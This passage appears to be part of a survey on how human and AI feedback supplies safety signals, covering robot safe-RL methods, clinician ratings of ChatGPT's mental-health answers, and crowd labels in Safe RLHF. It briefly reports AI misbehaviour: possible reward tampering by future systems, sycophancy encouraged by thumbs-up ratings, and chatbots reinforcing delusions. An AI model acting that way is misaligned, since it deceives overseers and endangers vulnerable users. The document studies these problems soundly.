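In the arena without walls, the ReQueST agent ate two of the three apples on average. A standard reinforcement learning agent, which lost a point for every fall, ate all three, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. With penalties of 5 or 10 points, it didn't learn the task. ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training, all caused by contractors' mistakes while exploring. Rahtz and colleagues then removed all recordings that contained unsafe events and repeated the process with new curves. The resulting agent was about as safe as before, so the method doesn't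 depend on recordings of accidents.

In the arena with the blocks, the standard agent pushed them apart. This fixed its reward at a high level for the rest of the episode, and the agent barely learned to collect apples. ReQueST took its reward from the contractors' curves instead and was the only method that learned the task.

The simulator counted falls and contacts with the blocks, so the evaluation had an external criterion. But the contractors had been told that these were the dangers, so the count measures how well they and the reward model followed that instruction, not whether the contractors would have noticed the dangers without it.

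Rahtz and colleagues explicitly assume that people can recognise unsafe states, or at least the states around them. They mention a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where the change from safe to unsafe is almost instantaneous. They also think the assumption may be too strong for future AI systems, which might tamper with their rewards in ways people cannot recognise.

### One label for a whole stretch

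Labelling every moment takes a lot of work, so Chirra and colleagues ask for only one label per stretch of behaviour. In their method, Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), the evaluator watches a complete run and then marks each stretch as unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe state. The program has to infer which states made a stretch unsafe.

In principle, the probability that a stretch is safe is the product of the probabilities that its states are safe. For long stretches this product becomes very small. With 100 states that are each safe with probability 0.95, it is only 0.006. Training on such small numbers is unstable, so Chirra and colleagues copy the label of a stretch onto every state in it and train an ordinary classifier on the states. Many of these labels are wrong, but if the evaluator makes no mistakes, the only mislabelled states are safe ones that share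 a stretch with an unsafe state.

Suppose a state occurs n₁ times in stretches labelled safe and n₂ times in stretches labelled unsafe. The classifier's best estimate of the probability that it is safe is

p = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

and the learned cost is 1 if p is below one half, and 0 otherwise. For the kitchen robot, the counts might look like this:

| State | n₁ | n₂ | p | Learned cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
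| Robot crosses an empty floor | 90 | 30 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Robot leaves a hot pan at the edge of the counter | 0 | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| Robot lifts a pan from the stove | 5 | 15 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Robot pushes the pantry door into someone | 12 | 4 | 0.75 | 0 |

Lifting the pan is harmless, but it gets a cost of 1 because the robot often leaves the pan at the edge soon afterwards. More data or shorter stretches should make such false alarms rarer, though only labels on single states are guaranteed to remove them. False alarms make the robot too cautious. But if they are the only errors, the learned cost is never too low, so a policy that is safe by the learned cost is also safe by the true one.

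The pantry door is the exception. The evaluator sees nothing wrong in most of those stretches, so the cost model learns that the blow is harmless.

RLSF chooses which runs to show the evaluator by sorting similar states into groups and tracking which groups already have labels. A state is novel if its group has no label, and the evaluator sees only runs that contain enough novel states. Questions become rarer as the robot settles into familiar behaviour. With about 1,950 questions on average, this rule worked better than choosing runs at random or by the model's uncertainty, each with 2,000 questions. The rule relies on the first label being right, because a wrong label on a familiar state is rechecked only if something new happens in the same run. In Road Runner, rechecking the labels made the Blocker far more reliable.

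Chirra and colleagues compared RLSF with PPO-Lagrangian trained on the true cost. In 7 of 11 environments, RLSF reached roughly 80% or more of PPO-Lagrangian's performance. This was a strict test, since they compared RLSF's average over six runs with the best run on the true cost. In the Goal task, the simple point robot earned a reward of 24.7 with the learned cost and 26.2 with the true cost, and stayed within the cost limit in both cases. In the harder Push task, it earned 2.7 with the learned cost and 6.0 with the true cost. The cost model from the point robot's Goal task could also train the four-legged Doggo without new labels. Doggo earned 1.20 with this model and stayed within the cost limit of 40. With the true cost, it earned 1.45 but slightly exceeded the limit.

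The evaluator labelled single states in the Goal and Push tasks, where the obstacles are small and the robot touches them only briefly, so those results do not show that labels on long stretches are enough. Chirra and colleagues also used single-state labels in their driving tasks, where an untrained car behaves so badly that every long stretch would have been unsafe. One label per episode was enough only in the other environments, which mostly limit a robot's speed or position.

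Chirra and colleagues generated all the labels with a script that had access to the true cost, and they also gave the method the cost limit. They say that experiments with real people would be valuable.

### Learning the limit as well

An evaluator who finds a run unsafe has some idea of how much danger is too much, but probably couldn't put a number on it. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, learn this limit together with the cost. The evaluator says which of two runs is preferable and marks each as safe or unsafe.

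For the comparisons they use the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula that turns scores into probabilities of choice. If the learned total costs of two runs are C₁ and C₂, then

P(evaluator prefers run 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(C₁ − C₂))

They treat the label "safe" as one more comparison, this time with an imaginary run that lies exactly on the evaluator's limit. They give this imaginary run a cost of 0, so that

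P(evaluator calls the run safe) = 1 / (1 + e^C)

A run with C = −2 is then safe with probability 0.88, and one with C = 2 is safe with probability 0.12. The scale sets the limit at zero, so nobody has to choose one. The learner only has to keep its average learned cost at or below zero.

Averaging costs over runs creates a new problem. Suppose nine runs out of ten are 2 points below the true limit and the tenth is 38 points above it, so the true average is 2 points over the limit. A cost model that gives −2 to the nine runs and 3 to the tenth ranks them correctly and gets all ten safety labels right, but its average is −1.5, so the unsafe policy passes. Li and colleagues expect this kind of error to be common, since one collision often leads to others, giving a few runs very high costs. Their remedy, a "dead zone", measures unsafe runs against a value δ above zero during training, which pushes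 the learned costs of those runs further up.

They tested the method in Safety-Gymnasium, always with PPO-Lagrangian as the training program.

| Source of the cost | Goal: reward | Goal: true cost (limit 20) | Button: reward | Button: true cost (limit 40) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark | 23.5 | 20.7 | 9.0 | 38.3 |
| Preferences, with dead zone | 23.4 | 18.5 | 8.7 | 37.5 |
| Preferences, standard model | 24.3 | 27.0 | 9.0 | 50.8 |
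| RLSF | 5.8 | 8.2 | −2.0 | 4.3 |

In the Button task, the standard model judged 82% of runs correctly and the model with the dead zone 80%, yet the robot trained on the standard model went far over the limit. As with the later Blockers, accuracy on stored examples was a poor predictor of safety. RLSF did much worse here than in its own study. Li and colleagues attribute this to false alarms from labelling long stretches. Chirra and colleagues had avoided these false alarms in the Goal task by labelling single states.

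The dead zone cannot fully solve the problem of severe runs, because a scratch and a disaster get the same "unsafe" label. Li and colleagues start with δ = 1 and later adjust it until the model classifies the same share of runs as unsafe as the evaluator does. This matches how often runs are unsafe, but not how severe they are. Their evidence that 1 is a good starting value comes from a comparison with the true costs, which a team with only human labels would not have.

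A script answered all 20,000 questions in the robot and driving experiments, using the true cost and the true limit. The runs in the first 18,000 questions also came from a learner trained on the true cost. Human labels appear only in a small test with a language model, which used existing data from a method called Safe RLHF. An AI judge scored the results of that test, so harm was not counted directly. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes feedback without noise or inconsistency.

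### What a crowd has in common

People who give feedback often want different things. One person may want a kitchen robot to be fast and another may want it to be quiet, but neither wants to be burned. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) try to extract the preferences that users share. They assume that each user's reward is the sum of a personal part and a common penalty of −K for every unsafe action. If a run has L steps and the personal part stays between −M and M at each step, then K > 2LM guarantees that every user prefers any safe run to any unsafe one.

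For 100 steps and M = 1, K has to be more than 200, so no amount of speed or quiet over the whole run can make up for a single unsafe step. This is a strong assumption about people, because many will accept some danger to save time, for example by crossing against a red light to catch a bus.

A single reward model trained on everyone's preferences learns to rate safe runs above unsafe ones, but it also reflects the personal wishes of whoever supplied most of the data. Lin and Brown therefore use a program that estimates what kind of user gave each set of answers and learns a way of behaving that suits each kind, rather than adding the single model to the reward for a new task. A second program carries out the new task by switching between these behaviours, all of which should avoid the shared dangers.

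In six simulated control environments, this method had 2% to 3% of the safety cost of a learner trained only on the task. It earned 92% to 93% of the reward of a method given the true safety signal. The averages hardly changed when one group supplied ten times as much data as the others.

Lin and Brown also simulated the crowd, generating its preferences from several task rewards and one common safety penalty. They did the same in a small test modelled on a chatbot. This built in the consensus that the method is meant to find, and they note that real crowds may not have one. When they flipped some of the labels at random, safety got worse while task performance stayed nearly the same, so a developer who watched only the task reward would not notice the decline in safety.

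Random flips are also a fairly optimistic model of human error. If everyone in the household overlooks the pantry door, it never becomes part of the shared penalty. An objection to peanuts can look like a personal preference if only the person with a peanut allergy raises it.

### Dangers inferred from careful behaviour

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning uses demonstrations instead of judgements. People or programs perform a task safely, and the learner infers what they were avoiding. If a demonstrator passed up a quicker route, that route was presumably unsafe.

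*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) used demonstrations from real people, who steered robots through four Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a keyboard. All 40 demonstrations for each task had a cost of zero, but the learners were not nearly as safe. In the Goal task, a learner with no safety signal had an average cost of 49. The paper's own method, SafeQIL, reduced this to 34, while two established methods averaged about 63 in their main settings. In a task where the robot only had to stay within a boundary, one of the established methods cut the cost from 392 to 5. The demonstrators clearly knew how to avoid the hazards, so the difficulty was inferring the rule from their example. Papadopoulos and Vouros also tuned the methods for a good balance between reward and cost, which requires the benchmark's cost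 function.

One reason for the difficulty is that safe demonstrations contain no examples of danger. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) describes a program that generates similar behaviour that would earn more reward and treats it as probably forbidden. The paper's demonstrations came from solving each task mathematically under a known constraint, so every detour had a reason. If a person walked the long way around a kitchen table out of habit, the program would learn to avoid a danger that does not exist.

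## Psychiatrists who rate a chatbot's answers

A script can't judge a chatbot's answer to a person who may be thinking about suicide the way it can label a simulated robot's behaviour. The danger depends on who reads the answer and what they do next, which can't be determined from the text. Developers have therefore asked clinicians, who judge this kind of danger in their work, to act as overseers.

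### How clinicians shaped an update to ChatGPT

On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5, then the default model in ChatGPT, to improve its answers to people in distress. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the work, which covered psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance, meaning an attachment to the chatbot that crowds out other people or obligations. Such conversations are a tiny share of ChatGPT's use, but OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week, more than a million people, showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

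More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped OpenAI. Some wrote ideal answers to prompts about mental health, some analysed the model's answers, some rated the safety of answers from different models, and some gave general advice. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, on how to recognise a sensitive conversation and what good and bad answers look like. Outside experts reviewed the definitions. OpenAI then used the guides to teach the model and to track its performance before and after release.

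This makes part of the evaluation circular. In one published example, a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The updated model acknowledges the fear, states that no aircraft can do this, and suggests calming exercises and people to contact. If such a flat denial made some people with psychosis leave the conversation, the test would still count it as a success as long as the guide recommended it. The experts' review makes a bad guide less likely, but it is also clinical judgement and includes no information about what happened to users.

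### One update, different baselines

OpenAI measured the update in three ways. It ran automated tests, each with more than 1,000 difficult conversations, to compare the update with the August version of GPT-5. Clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 answers to compare the update with GPT-4o, an older model. OpenAI also estimated the change in real use since August.

| Area | Automated test, August | Automated test, October | Fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, by clinicians' ratings | Fewer undesired answers than in August, in real use |
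| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis and mania | 27% | 92% | 39% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 52% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 42% | 80% |

The rise from 27% to 92% is not directly comparable with the clinicians' 39%. The first two figures are the shares of answers that followed the guides, so undesired answers fell from 73% to 8%. That is a drop of 89% relative to the August model, whereas the clinicians' figure is relative to GPT-4o.

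OpenAI's earlier announcement, *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), reported that the August model gave at least 25% fewer poor answers than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. If GPT-4o gives 100 undesired answers, the August model gives at most 75, and the October model gives 61 by the clinicians' ratings. The drop from August to October is then at most 19%. This estimate is rough because the two announcements may have used different conversations, but it is far below 89%.

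OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains some of the gap. Language models graded the answers against OpenAI's own policies, and the company built the tests around cases in which its existing models did not yet give ideal answers. A model will score low on a test built from its own failures, and a different model would probably score higher even if it were no better overall. On two self-harm tests that OpenAI already had, the scores rose much less, from 0.874 to 0.933 and from 0.805 to 0.890.

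The clinicians' ratings are the better evidence because clinicians could object to an answer that followed the guides. The ratings are still not fully independent, because the raters came from the same network as the clinicians who wrote ideal answers. OpenAI does not say whether any raters also wrote ideal answers, or whether they knew which model had written the answer they were rating.

### Why 74% agreement can mean little

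OpenAI also reports how often its clinicians reached the same conclusion about whether an answer was desirable: between 71% and 77% of the time. This sounds respectable, but two raters who approve of most answers will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of inter-rater agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two clinicians agree on 74% of answers and each approves 60%. By chance, both would approve 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% and both would object to 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, so p_e is 52%. Kappa is then 0.22 / 0.48, or about 0.46. If each instead approves 80% and they still agree on 74%, p_e rises to 68% and kappa falls to 0.06 / 0.32, or about 0.19.

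| Out of 100 answers | Each approves 60 | Each approves 80 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both approve | 47 | 67 |
| Both object | 27 | 7 |
| They disagree | 26 | 26 |
| Kappa | 0.46 | 0.19 |

In the right-hand column, at least one clinician objects to each of 33 answers, but both object to only 7 of them. A safety signal depends mainly on the bad answers, and the two clinicians rarely agree on which answers are bad. OpenAI calls its clinicians' reliability "fair" but doesn't publish their approval rates, so nobody outside the company can calculate kappa.

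### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller study, *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, and published much more about their raters. They wrote 90 prompts that a person with mental health problems might send to a chatbot. The prompts covered ten kinds of risk, such as encouraging suicidal thoughts or criticising behaviour caused by attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), at three levels of severity and three levels of directness. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered all 90.

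Three psychiatrists practised with the rating scales and discussed their differences for 90 minutes. Each then rated all 360 answers from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written them. Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which suits scores better than kappa does. In words, it is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers:

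ICC = V_answers / (V_answers + V_raters + V_rest)

V_answers is the variance due to differences between the answers. V_raters is the variance due to some raters being stricter than others, and V_rest is all other variance, including that from slips and from one rater's dislike of a particular answer. By convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor and one of 0.75 or more is excellent.

| Factor | Rater A's average | Rater B's average | Rater C's average | ICC |
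| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.087 |
| Likelihood of harm | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 | 0.161 |
| Severity of harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.186 |
| Correctness | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 | 0.204 |
| Empathy | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.204 |
| Relevance | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 | 0.256 |
| Practical next steps | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 | 0.274 |
| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.295 |

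Agreement between the psychiatrists was in the poor range for every factor. With all factors pooled, the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) was 0.269, so only about 27% of the variation in ratings reflected differences between the answers.

Jafari and colleagues describe the two harm scales inconsistently. In their appendix, 5 means no foreseeable harm and 1 means that death or irreversible harm is likely. Their discussion treats higher scores as more harm, and concludes that Rater C found the answers both more harmful and less adequate than the other raters did. But the psychiatrists had the appendix's descriptions on screen while rating, and by those descriptions C saw the least harm and B the most. If higher scores meant more harm, C would have considered most of the 360 answers likely to lead to death or irreversible harm. C apparently thought the answers fairly harmless but not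 very good. The direction of the scale doesn't affect the ICCs.

All the average harm scores lie between 3.9 and 4.8 on a scale where 5 is harmless, so the set probably contained few clearly dangerous answers. When answers are much alike, V_answers is small and the ICC is low even if the raters differ by less than a point. The study therefore shows that psychiatrists could not consistently rank the mostly acceptable answers these models gave, and a model that is already fairly safe has to learn from such rankings. It does not show that psychiatrists would disagree about an answer that recommended a lethal dose.

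Disagreement was also greater on some topics. Jafari and colleagues measured it by the average distance of the three scores from their mean, across all eight factors. It was 0.598 points for answers about suicidal thoughts and 0.461 for those about ADHD, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers had expected more agreement on suicide because its safety rules are clearer. They suggest that the psychiatrists tolerate different amounts of risk and disagree about how directive a chatbot should be. However, the gap is modest, and the measure includes disagreement about matters such as empathy. Answers about hallucinations produced slightly more disagreement than those about suicide, at 0.602.

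### Three outlooks and their average

In interviews after the ratings, each psychiatrist described a different approach. Rater A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone and was lenient if it couldn't. Rater B cared most about whether the user would seek help, and regarded a safe but cold answer as a failure if it made the user close the chat. Rater C stressed that the chatbot has no information about a user's culture, isolation or access to care, and so wanted its answers to state its limits explicitly.

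These views explain the scores for boundaries better than carelessness would. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers because few reminded the user that they came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if an answer suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers that A gave a 4.

The average of 4 and 2 is 3, which on this scale describes an answer with a partial disclaimer, such as "I'm not a doctor", that is still a little too directive. Neither psychiatrist had described the answer that way. A model trained on the average might learn to add a vague disclaimer, which A considers unnecessary and C considers insufficient.

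The scale made the disagreement worse. A 4 requires both a clear statement of the chatbot's role and a recommendation to seek care when needed, while a 2 means the answer has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment. An answer that recommends a professional and makes no diagnosis, but doesn't mention that it comes from an AI, fits neither description. Psychiatrist A gave weight to the recommendation and psychiatrist C to the missing statement. Asking about the two separately would probably have brought their scores closer, although they would still have disagreed about whether the statement is necessary.

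More raters would make the averages more repeatable, because V_raters and V_rest are both divided by the number of raters, k. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raises the pooled ICC from 0.269 to 0.525. If other psychiatrists disagreed as much as these three, nine would be enough to reach 0.75 overall, and 32 to reach it for boundaries. A second panel of that size would get similar averages, but it would also be averaging different opinions about what a chatbot owes its users, and a stable average does not show which opinion is right. For this reason, Jafari and colleagues call averaging a policy choice. They propose that raters declare their outlook beforehand, that developers keep the outlooks separate in the data, and that strong disagreement lead to more cautious behaviour or human review.

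The panel was too small to show how common these outlooks are. Only one psychiatrist held each outlook, so the study can't separate the outlook from that psychiatrist's habits. In the interviews, they could also have given tidy explanations they came up with after the fact. All three trained in the United States. Each rated every answer only once, so some of the apparent disagreement could be inconsistency within a single rater, though that can hardly explain C's 332 identical scores.

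The raters also judged single answers without the rest of the conversation. Rater B said they had to imagine who would receive the answer, and that another rater might imagine someone else.

### Narrower questions

Clinicians can agree much better than this. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) studied VERA-MH, an open test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk. They had language models play users in 90 conversations of up to 20 turns with three general-purpose chatbots. Six clinicians rated the conversations, with three rating each one.

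The clinicians filled in a form with 30 specific items instead of judging an answer's overall quality. One item, for example, is whether the chatbot asked at least one clear, direct question about safety or suicidal thoughts when needed. Their choices determined a rating on each of five dimensions, such as detecting risk and guiding the user to human care. Agreement among the clinicians, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, was 0.77. All three gave the same rating in 74.7% of cases, so any two of them agreed about 83% of the time. An alpha of 0.77 implies that chance alone would have produced only about 26% agreement. An AI judge using the same form agreed with the clinicians' consensus at 0.81.

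*VERA-MH* (2026) partly credits narrower questions and a fixed order for answering them. Another reason may be that all six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company behind the test, and received feedback on their ratings after each batch of 30 conversations. Jafari and colleagues warn that long calibration can produce conformity instead of better judgement, and they kept their own session short partly for that reason.

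The rating form can leave something out, just as a written cost function can. Clinicians may agree perfectly that a chatbot gave the number of a crisis line, while the form has no place to record that the user had already called it and got no help.

### Longer conversations and outside tests

Danger can also build over many messages, which ratings of single answers miss. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT might recommend a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide but give an unsafe answer much later in the same conversation. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) announced tests that simulate long conversations.

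OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes how the company trained ChatGPT to interpret requests using earlier signs of distress. OpenAI also introduced safety summaries, which are short notes about worrying earlier conversations. A separate model writes them, and ChatGPT can use them for a limited time. Clinicians advised on when to write a summary and how much history to include. In internal tests of long conversations, safe answers increased by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI does not give the starting rates, so a 50% increase could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

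In September OpenAI released MentalHealthBench, a test that other developers can use. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes how more than 80 licensed experts helped to build it. The test covers everyday stress and difficult relationships as well as emergencies.

Outside groups have begun testing models against their own criteria. In August 2026 Transluce, an independent research organisation, published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 versions of AI models. Automated judges looked for 14 kinds of behaviour, which Transluce had defined with over 30 clinical experts. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of the relevant conversations. The newest models did so in about 2% to 36%, and almost never endorsed suicide. They did worse in less obvious cases, such as when a user asked for a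 story about suicide that seemed to be about the user.

This is better evidence of progress than a developer's score on its own guides, although OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised data that helped make the simulated users realistic. Other reports are less favourable. *AI Chatbots Show Persistent Safety Risks in Mental Health Support, Study Finds* (GMJ News, 2026) describes a clinical audit of 810 conversations in which chatbots frequently made users' psychological vulnerabilities worse. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the teen version failed in five key areas when Common Sense Media tested it. These findings can all be true, since the groups tested different products against different standards. However, these tests all assess what the chatbot wrote, and a fully external criterion would have to measure what happened to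 the person afterwards.

### Outcomes as the criterion

In a related task, predicting which patients will harm themselves, researchers have compared clinicians' judgement with later events. Jafari and colleagues write that clinical judgement of suicide risk is only marginally better than chance, but the meta-analysis they cite does not support that claim. *Meta-Analysis of Longitudinal Cohort Studies of Suicide Risk Assessment among Psychiatric Patients* (2016) examined risk scales and statistical combinations of risk factors, and Large, Kaneson and colleagues state in it that they did not examine the kind of judgement clinicians usually make. *Suicide risk assessment*, a 2026 review, uses a similar phrase to describe a different meta-analysis, of individual risk factors.

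The methods that Large and colleagues did examine predicted suicide better than chance but were not very useful for individual patients. They classified 56% of the people who later died by suicide as high-risk. Over about five years, 5.5% of high-risk patients died by suicide, compared with 0.9% of the rest.

*Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models* (Corke, Mullin and colleagues, 2021) included clinicians' judgement. The odds of suicide were 4.7 times as high among patients whom clinicians considered high-risk as among other patients. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 2.1 to 10.9, but it lies entirely above 1, the ratio expected from guessing. The ratio for machine learning was 11.6, though the difference could be due to chance.

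Other studies report mixed results. *Development and validation of the Durham Risk Score* describes a meta-analysis in which clinicians missed 69% of the patients who later harmed themselves and wrongly flagged 15% of those who didn't. It also describes a study in which clinicians predicted suicide attempts with moderate accuracy but predicted deaths by suicide no better than chance. In *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial*, clinicians missed only 26% of the patients who later injured themselves but wrongly flagged 48% of the others.

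These results show that experts' confidence and training can't replace a comparison with outcomes. They don't show that the clinicians' ratings of chatbots are wrong, because predicting what a patient will do is a different skill from recognising a good answer. Large and colleagues point out that comparing predictions with outcomes also has a weakness. If a clinician correctly identifies a patient in danger and treatment then prevents the suicide, the prediction counts as a false alarm.

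There is little of this evidence for chatbots based on language models. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a review in *npj Digital Medicine* that covered 119 papers on mental health harms from such chatbots. According to the review, it remains unclear how often several of these harms, including sycophancy, occur and how they affect users.

A trial that counted deaths would have to be very large. Suppose that a better chatbot reduced suicides among high-risk patients by a fifth, from 5.5% to 4.4% over five years. A common rule of thumb puts the number of patients needed in each group at 16 × p(1 − p) / d², where p is the average rate and d is the difference between the groups:

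16 × 0.0495 × 0.9505 / 0.011² ≈ 6,200

By the time such a trial ended, the developer would have replaced the model many times.

Less severe outcomes are more practical to measure. Jafari and colleagues cite a randomised trial of Woebot, an earlier chatbot, with young adults who had symptoms of depression and anxiety. A developer could similarly assign consenting users to one of two versions of a model and ask a month later about their symptoms and whether they had seen a professional. The answers would be self-reported, and the users in most danger may be the least likely to reply. But the answers would be independent of the guides and the clinicians' ratings, and they would be harder to improve by flattering users than the thumbs-up ratings that misled OpenAI in April 2025.

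## Crowd workers and AI judges who label language models' answers

Developers cannot ask psychiatrists to rate hundreds of thousands of answers, so for training on that scale they have hired crowd workers, who do short labelling tasks for pay, and have increasingly used other language models. Both work from instructions that someone else wrote, so a label depends on the wording of the instructions as well as on the rater.

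### Separate labels for help and harm

The standard way to train a chatbot on people's judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the chatbot learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. But a single preference can mix judgements of helpfulness and harm. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed plan is both more helpful and more harmful than a refusal. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) therefore collected separate judgements of helpfulness and harm, and trained the chatbot to be as helpful as possible while keeping harm below a limit.

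*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes in detail how more than 70 college-educated crowd workers labelled a language model's answers to questions. The workers first checked each question and answer together against 14 categories of harm, such as violence, self-harm and privacy violation, and marked the answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked several answers to the same question, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The larger version of the dataset has 333,963 safety labels and, for each ranking, 361,903 pairs of compared answers.

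The cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels together. Let C(y) be the predicted cost of answer y, and let s be +1 if the crowd workers called the answer harmful and −1 if they called it harmless. For a pair in which they ranked y₁ as more harmful than y₂, training makes this loss as small as possible:

−log σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)) − log σ(s₁C(y₁)) − log σ(s₂C(y₂))

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), as in the Bradley–Terry model. The first term is small when the more harmful answer has the higher cost. The other two are small when harmful answers have costs above zero and harmless ones have costs below it. Suppose a user asks how to steal from a grocery shop, and y₁ explains how while y₂ refuses. If y₁ has a cost of 2 and y₂ a cost of −1, the loss is 0.49. If y₂ instead has a cost of 1, the order is still right but the refusal counts as harmful, and the loss rises to 1.75.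 The loss makes zero the border between safe and unsafe, as in the method that Li and colleagues later used with robots.

Ideally, every answer would have a cost of at most zero. Dai and colleagues considered this too hard to enforce, so they limited the average cost and used the Lagrangian method to adjust the penalty. They also tried seven fixed penalties between 0.01 and 100. The extreme values improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other, and the moderate ones did worse than the adjustable penalty.

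### Who judged the result

The team trained Alpaca-7B, a small language model, in three rounds. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the model with new prompts to find its weaknesses and added the successful attacks to the training data. The share of harmful answers on a separate set of test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%.

The project's own crowd workers made that count. Dai and colleagues had also written part of the test around the same 14 categories, so the evaluation was close to circular. New prompts guard against memorised answers, but both the training and the test could miss a harm outside the categories. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the list may be incomplete.

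As a further check, the team had GPT-4, which had no part in the labelling, compare the models' answers in pairs. Human evaluators did the same, and the team converted both sets of results into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. The final model gained 268 points for harmlessness with GPT-4 as judge and 238 with human judges. By the usual Elo formula, a 238-point gain means people would find its answer less harmful than the original model's about 80% of the time. These results support a real improvement but don't confirm the figure of 2.45%.

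The team's quickest test was the most circular, because it used a cost model trained on labels from all three rounds. That model classified 86% of held-out answers correctly, which is too inaccurate to be of much use for measuring a rate of harm near 2%.

### What has changed since 2023

Most later work has kept the separate labels and changed the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and adds a constraint that holds with high probability. An average can also look fine while a few answers are terrible, as with the robots' collisions. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, constrain the whole distribution of costs. In its strict form, their condition requires that the new model exceed any given level of cost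 no more often than a reference model does.

Other researchers have reduced the computation the method needs. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes SafeDPO, which replaces the reinforcement learning with ordinary supervised training. The paper's own method leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model writes its answer.

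None of these changes corrects a wrong label, because each limit applies to a cost that a model learned from people's judgements. The labels also carry over into later data and experiments. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) is a later dataset with separate preferences for help and harm, and *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still takes its harm signal from a cost model in the Beaver series.

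*Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) shows how easily this reuse becomes circular. In one set of experiments, the BeaverTails reward and cost models relabelled 10,000 training examples and then graded the result. This fairly tests whether an algorithm can recover known preferences, as with the scripted labels in robot experiments, but the score provides no new evidence about harm. Separate experiments in the paper used GPT-4-style evaluations.

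In their language-model test, Li and colleagues found that training for helpfulness alone produced a less harmful answer than the starting model in 60.7% of comparisons. Safe RLHF raised this to 76.5% and their method to 82.1%. They infer that being helpful conflicts less with avoiding harm in conversation than moving fast conflicts with avoiding collisions in robotics. A thief may want a complete plan for a theft, but most people with a medical question get more help from a safe answer.

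### How stable the labels are

In BeaverTails, crowd workers agreed on whether an answer was safe or unsafe 81.68% of the time. They labelled 55% of answers unsafe, so two raters guessing at that rate would agree about 51% of the time. Kappa, the measure that made the clinicians' 74% look weaker, corrects for this chance agreement. Here it is about 0.63, which is fairly good.

The harmlessness rankings are much less reliable. Raters agreed on 60.91% of them, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Agreement should have been helped by the procedure, since raters saw the safety labels from the first stage and had to rank safe answers above unsafe ones. The cost model therefore learns a fairly reliable boundary between safe and unsafe answers, but the rankings it learns from on each side of that boundary are close to noise.

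Asking crowd workers to judge helpfulness and safety separately helped somewhat. Dai and colleagues report 69% agreement on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when workers gave a single overall preference. When researchers inspected a tenth of the work, they approved at least 90% of the separate labels but less than 80% of the combined ones.

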